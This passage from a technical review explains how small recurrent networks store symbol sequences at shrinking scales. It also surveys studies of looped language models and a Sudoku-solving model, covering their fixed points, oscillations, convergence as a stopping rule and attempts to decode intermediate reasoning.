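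The four possible sequences give these states:

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| AA | (1.4, 0) |
| AB | (1, 0.4) |
| BA | (0.4, 1) |
| BB | (0, 1.4) |

All four lie on one straight line, in the order shown. A cut through the middle of the line separates sequences that start with A from those that start with B. But the second symbol alternates along the line (A, B, A, B), so no linear probe can decode it. The second symbol also has no direction of its own. Changing the first symbol from A to B moves the state by (−1, 1), and changing the second moves it by (−0.4, 0.4), a shorter distance in the same direction.

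With longer sequences, the sizes are 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. The sizes after the first add up to less than 0.67, so the first symbol always dominates. The ninth symbol is stored at about 0.0007, so numerical precision limits how much a network can hold.

Csordás and colleagues tested three explanations of the trained networks by editing the stored sequence and checking whether the output changed as intended. The first assumes separate directions for each position, and the second assumes separate directions for each pair of neighbouring symbols. For the onion, they subtracted the old symbol's vector and added the new one's, both scaled to suit the position. The table gives the percentage of edits that worked:

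| Units | Single positions | Neighbouring pairs | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The onion edit also works on the largest networks, which do have separate directions for each position, so its success alone does not show how a network stores its sequence. The other two edits fail in the small networks, which rules out the alternatives they assume. This is consistent with the probe results for networks of 64 units, where a linear probe recovered 1 per cent of sequences and a probe that peeled off one symbol at a time recovered 97 per cent.

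The sizes come from the gates. In a small network, the gates close gradually and together as the sequence goes on, so each new symbol enters at a smaller scale. In a large network, different units' gates close sharply at different positions, which gives each position its own units.

A dynamicist could find this somewhat encouraging. The network can access the second symbol only through a process that first removes the other one, and disturbing that process should have a predictable effect. In the two-unit example, suppose an experimenter replaces the first output, A, with B before it returns to the network. The state becomes (1, 0.4) − (0, 1) = (1, −0.6), and the next output is A, whereas someone who knew only that the second position holds B would have expected B.

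But the result mainly supports a broader notion of representation. The small networks still store identifiable symbols in identifiable positions, and an experimenter can replace one symbol and usually leave the rest intact. Csordás and colleagues construct a set of features for the onion, consisting of the symbols in order and whatever remains after removing them. The strong linear hypothesis fails, but the onion still fits Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature, which does not require a direction. The dynamics are needed to explain how the networks write and read their symbols, but this does not show that dynamical explanations replace representations.

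It is also uncertain how common this kind of storage is. Symbols stored this way can be accessed only in order or in reverse, so it would not suit a task that required looking up the fifth symbol directly. Csordás and colleagues found that it was the only solution in their smallest networks. They suspect that large language models could be under similar pressure to compress, because these models have far more features than dimensions, but they did not test this.

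## Language models that loop through the same layers

The Sokoban agent updates its state three times before each move, and extra updates improve its plans. Some recent language models similarly apply one block of layers repeatedly before producing each word. Their developers hope the models can reason during these loops instead of writing out every step. Researchers have looked for this reasoning in how the state changes from loop to loop and in what they can decode from it.

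### One block applied many times

An ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, passes each token (a word or part of a word) once through a stack of layers with different weights. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model called Huginn, which has three parts:

1. The prelude, two layers that turn the text into a list of numbers, e.
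2. The recurrent block, four layers that update a state, s. The state starts at random values, and the block runs as many times as the user chooses.
3. The coda, two layers that turn the final state into probabilities for the next token.

The update rule for loop i is

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1})

A network that is recurrent in time updates its state by x_t = F(u_t, x_{t−1}), where the input u_t can change at every step and the state carries information from earlier steps. Huginn instead receives the same input e on every loop and starts from a new random state for each token. It gets information about earlier tokens from values stored for them.

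Huginn receives the same input at every loop, as a search for fixed points requires, but its fixed points serve a different purpose from those in the three-bit memory. There, the attractor that the state occupies records past inputs. If Huginn's state settles at the same point from any random start, that point can depend only on the text, so its location must encode the result. For example, with a constant input e, the rule s_i = 0.5s_{i−1} + e leads to 2e from any starting state, and after ten loops less than 0.1 per cent of the starting state remains.

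Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, about 1.5 billion of them in the recurrent block. Geiping and colleagues trained it on about 800 billion tokens, varying the number of loops randomly around an average of about 32. At 32 loops, each token passes through the equivalent of 132 layers. In an earlier attempt, the model learned to ignore its incoming state, and it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one.

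The finished model does use its loops. These are its scores, in per cent, on two sets of science questions (ARC), a test of choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag), and a test of recalling scientific facts (SciQ):

| Loops | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.2 | 23.0 | 36.1 | 84.8 |
| 8 | 66.1 | 32.5 | 45.1 | 91.5 |
| 16 | 68.4 | 34.4 | 48.7 | 93.6 |
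| 32 | 69.9 | 38.2 | 65.2 | 93.5 |

When Huginn wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from zero with one loop to 34.8 per cent with 32. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, told it to give only the answer. It then solved 3.11 per cent of the problems with four loops and 4.93 per cent with 32, and did no better with 256. The loops therefore help Huginn when it writes out its reasoning, but they are a poor substitute for written reasoning.

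### Points, circles and drifts

Geiping and colleagues plotted the state's path for selected tokens over many loops. The state converges to a point for many tokens, circles for the "3" in a problem that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette", and drifts steadily in one direction for the word "wrong" in another question. The same patterns appeared from different random starting states.

The researchers suggest that circles might help with arithmetic and that a drift could count the loops. These are guesses from a few examples, because the researchers did not test them by altering the state.

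Circles and drifts also seem to be rare. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, classified the paths of all the tokens in the GSM8K test set. About 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens failed to settle with no introductory prompt, 0.14 per cent with the long prompt that Geiping and colleagues used for their plots of circles, and 0.01 per cent with the short prompt they used to test Huginn's maths. GSM8K is full of numbers, so circles should be common there if Huginn did arithmetic by circling.

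Blayney and colleagues warn that the exact rates depend on thresholds they chose by eye. A token counts as settled if, on at least 90 per cent of loops, its state points within about 18° of its final direction. A token whose state moves in a small circle would also pass this test, so circling could be more common than reported.

### Why the state settles

Blayney and colleagues also tracked the output of every layer in four looped language models. In Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model, each layer's output soon approached a fixed point. In the fourth, Ouro, the outputs kept drifting.

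The layers generally have different fixed points. If the whole block maps a state X back to X, each layer's output also returns to itself one loop later, so the state visits the same series of points on every loop. A researcher who checks the state once per loop sees it standing still, so this differs from the circling that Geiping and colleagues saw.

Much of this stability comes from the architecture. Blayney and colleagues found that most designs with random weights settled if they received the text again on every loop, but none settled otherwise. Ouro receives the text only at the start. Because untrained models can settle too, settling cannot by itself explain why a trained model gives good answers, as with the Continuous Thought Machine.

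To find out what stability does, the researchers trained small models in which one number, ρ, sets how much of the state carries over directly to the next loop. If we leave out the nonlinear part of the layers, the rule is roughly

s_i = ρs_{i−1} + e

With ρ = 0.25 and a start at zero, the state comes within 0.1 per cent of its resting value, 1.33e, after five loops. With ρ = 1 it never settles, reaching 16e after 16 loops and 128e after 128. The trained models followed the same pattern. When they ran for more than 16 loops, the most used in training, the ρ = 1 model's state kept growing and its predictions got worse, while the ρ = 0.25 model stayed steady. Because this experiment changed the dynamics by training new models, it shows that stability matters for running extra loops, but not what any particular fixed point contributes.

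Tokens also settle at different speeds. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token in Huginn as settled once its state changes by less than 2 per cent between loops, and reports that later tokens can settle before earlier ones.

### Fixed points for right and wrong answers

The clearest link between fixed points and answers comes from the hierarchical reasoning model (HRM), a puzzle solver with 27 million parameters rather than a language model. Given a Sudoku puzzle, HRM updates its state repeatedly and outputs a completed grid. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) describes HRM with the same kind of update rule as Huginn's, in which the puzzle stays constant while the state changes.

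Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM's error, averaged over many puzzles, falls smoothly over successive updates. But on a single hard puzzle that HRM solves, the error typically stays level for many updates and then drops suddenly to zero. On puzzles it fails to solve, its state sometimes wanders and sometimes settles at a fixed point that gives a wrong grid.

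For one puzzle, Ren and Liu started the state at many places around a correct fixed point and a false one. States that started nearer the correct point reached the right grid in one or two updates, while those that started nearer the false point stayed there for many updates or never left. By changing the starting state, they showed that the false point attracts nearby states, which would have been less clear from ordinary runs.

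Ren and Liu counted how many times a digit was repeated in a row, column or box. Along the line from the false point to the correct one, the count rises slightly and then falls to zero, so the false point is a shallow local minimum of this count. They say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises the count, but the count helps explain why this wrong answer attracts the state. Computing it requires reading the state as a Sudoku grid.

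Ren and Liu conclude that HRM seems to guess rather than reason. When they gave it nine relabelled versions of each puzzle (swapping all the 3s and 7s, for instance) and took a majority vote, its accuracy rose from 55.0 to 73.2 per cent. Success therefore depends partly on details unrelated to the puzzle's logic. The flat error is weaker evidence of guessing, because the state could make progress that does not yet show in the output.

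A correct answer need not be a fixed point. On very easy puzzles, such as those with one row missing, HRM sometimes found the right grid and then moved away from it. Adding partly solved puzzles to its training removed this problem.

These results are evidence against treating convergence as proof that reasoning has succeeded. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) says that fixed points in looped language models "signify the completion of the reasoning process". *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes a model designed to refine its output until the output has nearly stopped changing. Convergence can serve as a stopping rule, but the model may stop at a wrong answer.

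Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, measured how often looped models settle on a wrong answer. The Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), which stops when its state settles, stopped on every Sudoku puzzle in their test, and 8.9 per cent of its answers were wrong. When their own model, QRR, checks whether its state has settled, it ignores a kind of rotation that cannot affect its answer. It stopped on 98 per cent of the puzzles, and only 0.1 per cent of those answers were wrong. How reliably convergence indicates a correct answer can therefore vary between models.

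### Removing an oscillation

Near a correct solution, FPRM's state often flips from side to side as it settles, while HRM's spirals inward. Park and Rusch also changed the models' states as they ran, to test whether this oscillation makes the rest of the state settle more slowly.

Suppose u is the oscillating part of the state's distance from the fixed point, e now stands for the rest of that distance, and they follow

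u_{t+1} = −0.9u_t

e_{t+1} = 0.5e_t + 1.4u_t

If e and u both start at 1, e takes 44 steps to come within 0.01 of zero and stay there. If u starts at zero instead, e takes only seven steps. Without u, e would halve at every step, but u also changes e at each step and shrinks by only a tenth each time.

Park and Rusch did the same in the real models. They used the Jacobian at the fixed point to identify the slow oscillation, halved or removed it once, and let the model continue normally. The Jacobian accurately predicted how the rest of the state would respond and how much sooner it would settle. In FPRM, the answer stayed the same. Making this prediction without content labels is a clear success for the dynamical account, though only when the state is close to a solution.

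FPRM performed worse when the researchers repeatedly suppressed its oscillation before its answer had stabilised. The oscillation may therefore support the computation, but the experiment does not show which part. Alternatively, the repeated suppression may have disturbed something else.

### Looking for intermediate results

If a looped model reasons in steps, its intermediate results might appear in successive loops. Lu and colleagues looked for them in Huginn using problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the model might first compute 6 and then 7. They decoded the state after each loop with the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights directly, and with the coda lens, which passes the state through the coda first.

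The researchers used 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result should have risen up the list of likely tokens before the final one. Instead, both rose quickly in the early loops, and on average the final result ranked higher throughout. In most examples the two changed places around the sixth loop, which might be a sign of rechecking, but the researchers left this for later work.

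The lenses may be partly responsible for the failure. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer". Lu and colleagues therefore used only the layers that each lens decoded well, and they do not rule out hidden reasoning. Their arithmetic problems may also have been too easy, since a model could have learned the answer to 2 × 3 + 1 without computing the 6 as a separate step.

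*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) mentions an unreviewed project that also found no intermediate values in a version of Ouro. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) applies several lenses to eight looped models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses a lens based on the model's own dynamics. The lens multiplies a state by the average Jacobian of the layers that follow, which estimates the state's effect on a later layer, and then applies the output weights. It also gives a direction for each word, and researchers can add or remove that direction to test whether the model uses it.

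Some information about the final answer builds up over the loops. Blayney and colleagues trained linear probes on Huginn's states to choose answers to ARC-Easy questions. The probes became much more accurate over about the first ten loops and then levelled off. This fits gradual refinement better than a series of separate steps, but a probe for the final answer alone could miss such steps.

As with the Sokoban probes, researchers may decode a value that the model doesn't use. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) gives this warning about the logit lens. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) combines its probes of HRM with causal interventions.

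### What convergence leaves out

A small change to the earlier example shows why settling reveals so little about what a model computes. Let the rule be

s_i = 0.5s_{i−1} + Be

where e is again the text and B is a matrix that determines what the model extracts from it. The state settles at 2Be. Changing B changes the result completely, but the distance to the fixed point still halves on every loop. The eigenvalues determine how fast the computation finishes and are the same for every B.

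A dynamicist can reply that a full account would include B, and with it the fixed point for every text. But as with the three-bit memory, a list of cases is much less useful than a short description of what they have in common. "This point gives a legal grid" is such a description for HRM, but nobody has yet found one that works for the intermediate steps in looped language models.

None of these studies ties a particular orbit or fixed point to a particular step of reasoning. Ren and Liu come closest, but their fixed points correspond to completed grids, not to individual deductions, such as that a certain cell must contain a 4.

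Researchers could test whether the circle at the "3" in the omelette problem plays such a role. If the state's position on the circle encodes the number of eggs, moving the state part of the way round should change Huginn's answer as though the problem had given a different number. If holding the state at the centre leaves the answer unchanged, the circling is probably not needed. There is some reason to expect the answer to stay unchanged. Park and Rusch cite a 2026 paper by Gunn Kim reporting that looped transformers with the same architecture, training objective and performance can have different dynamics, and that in some of them the state never comes to rest.
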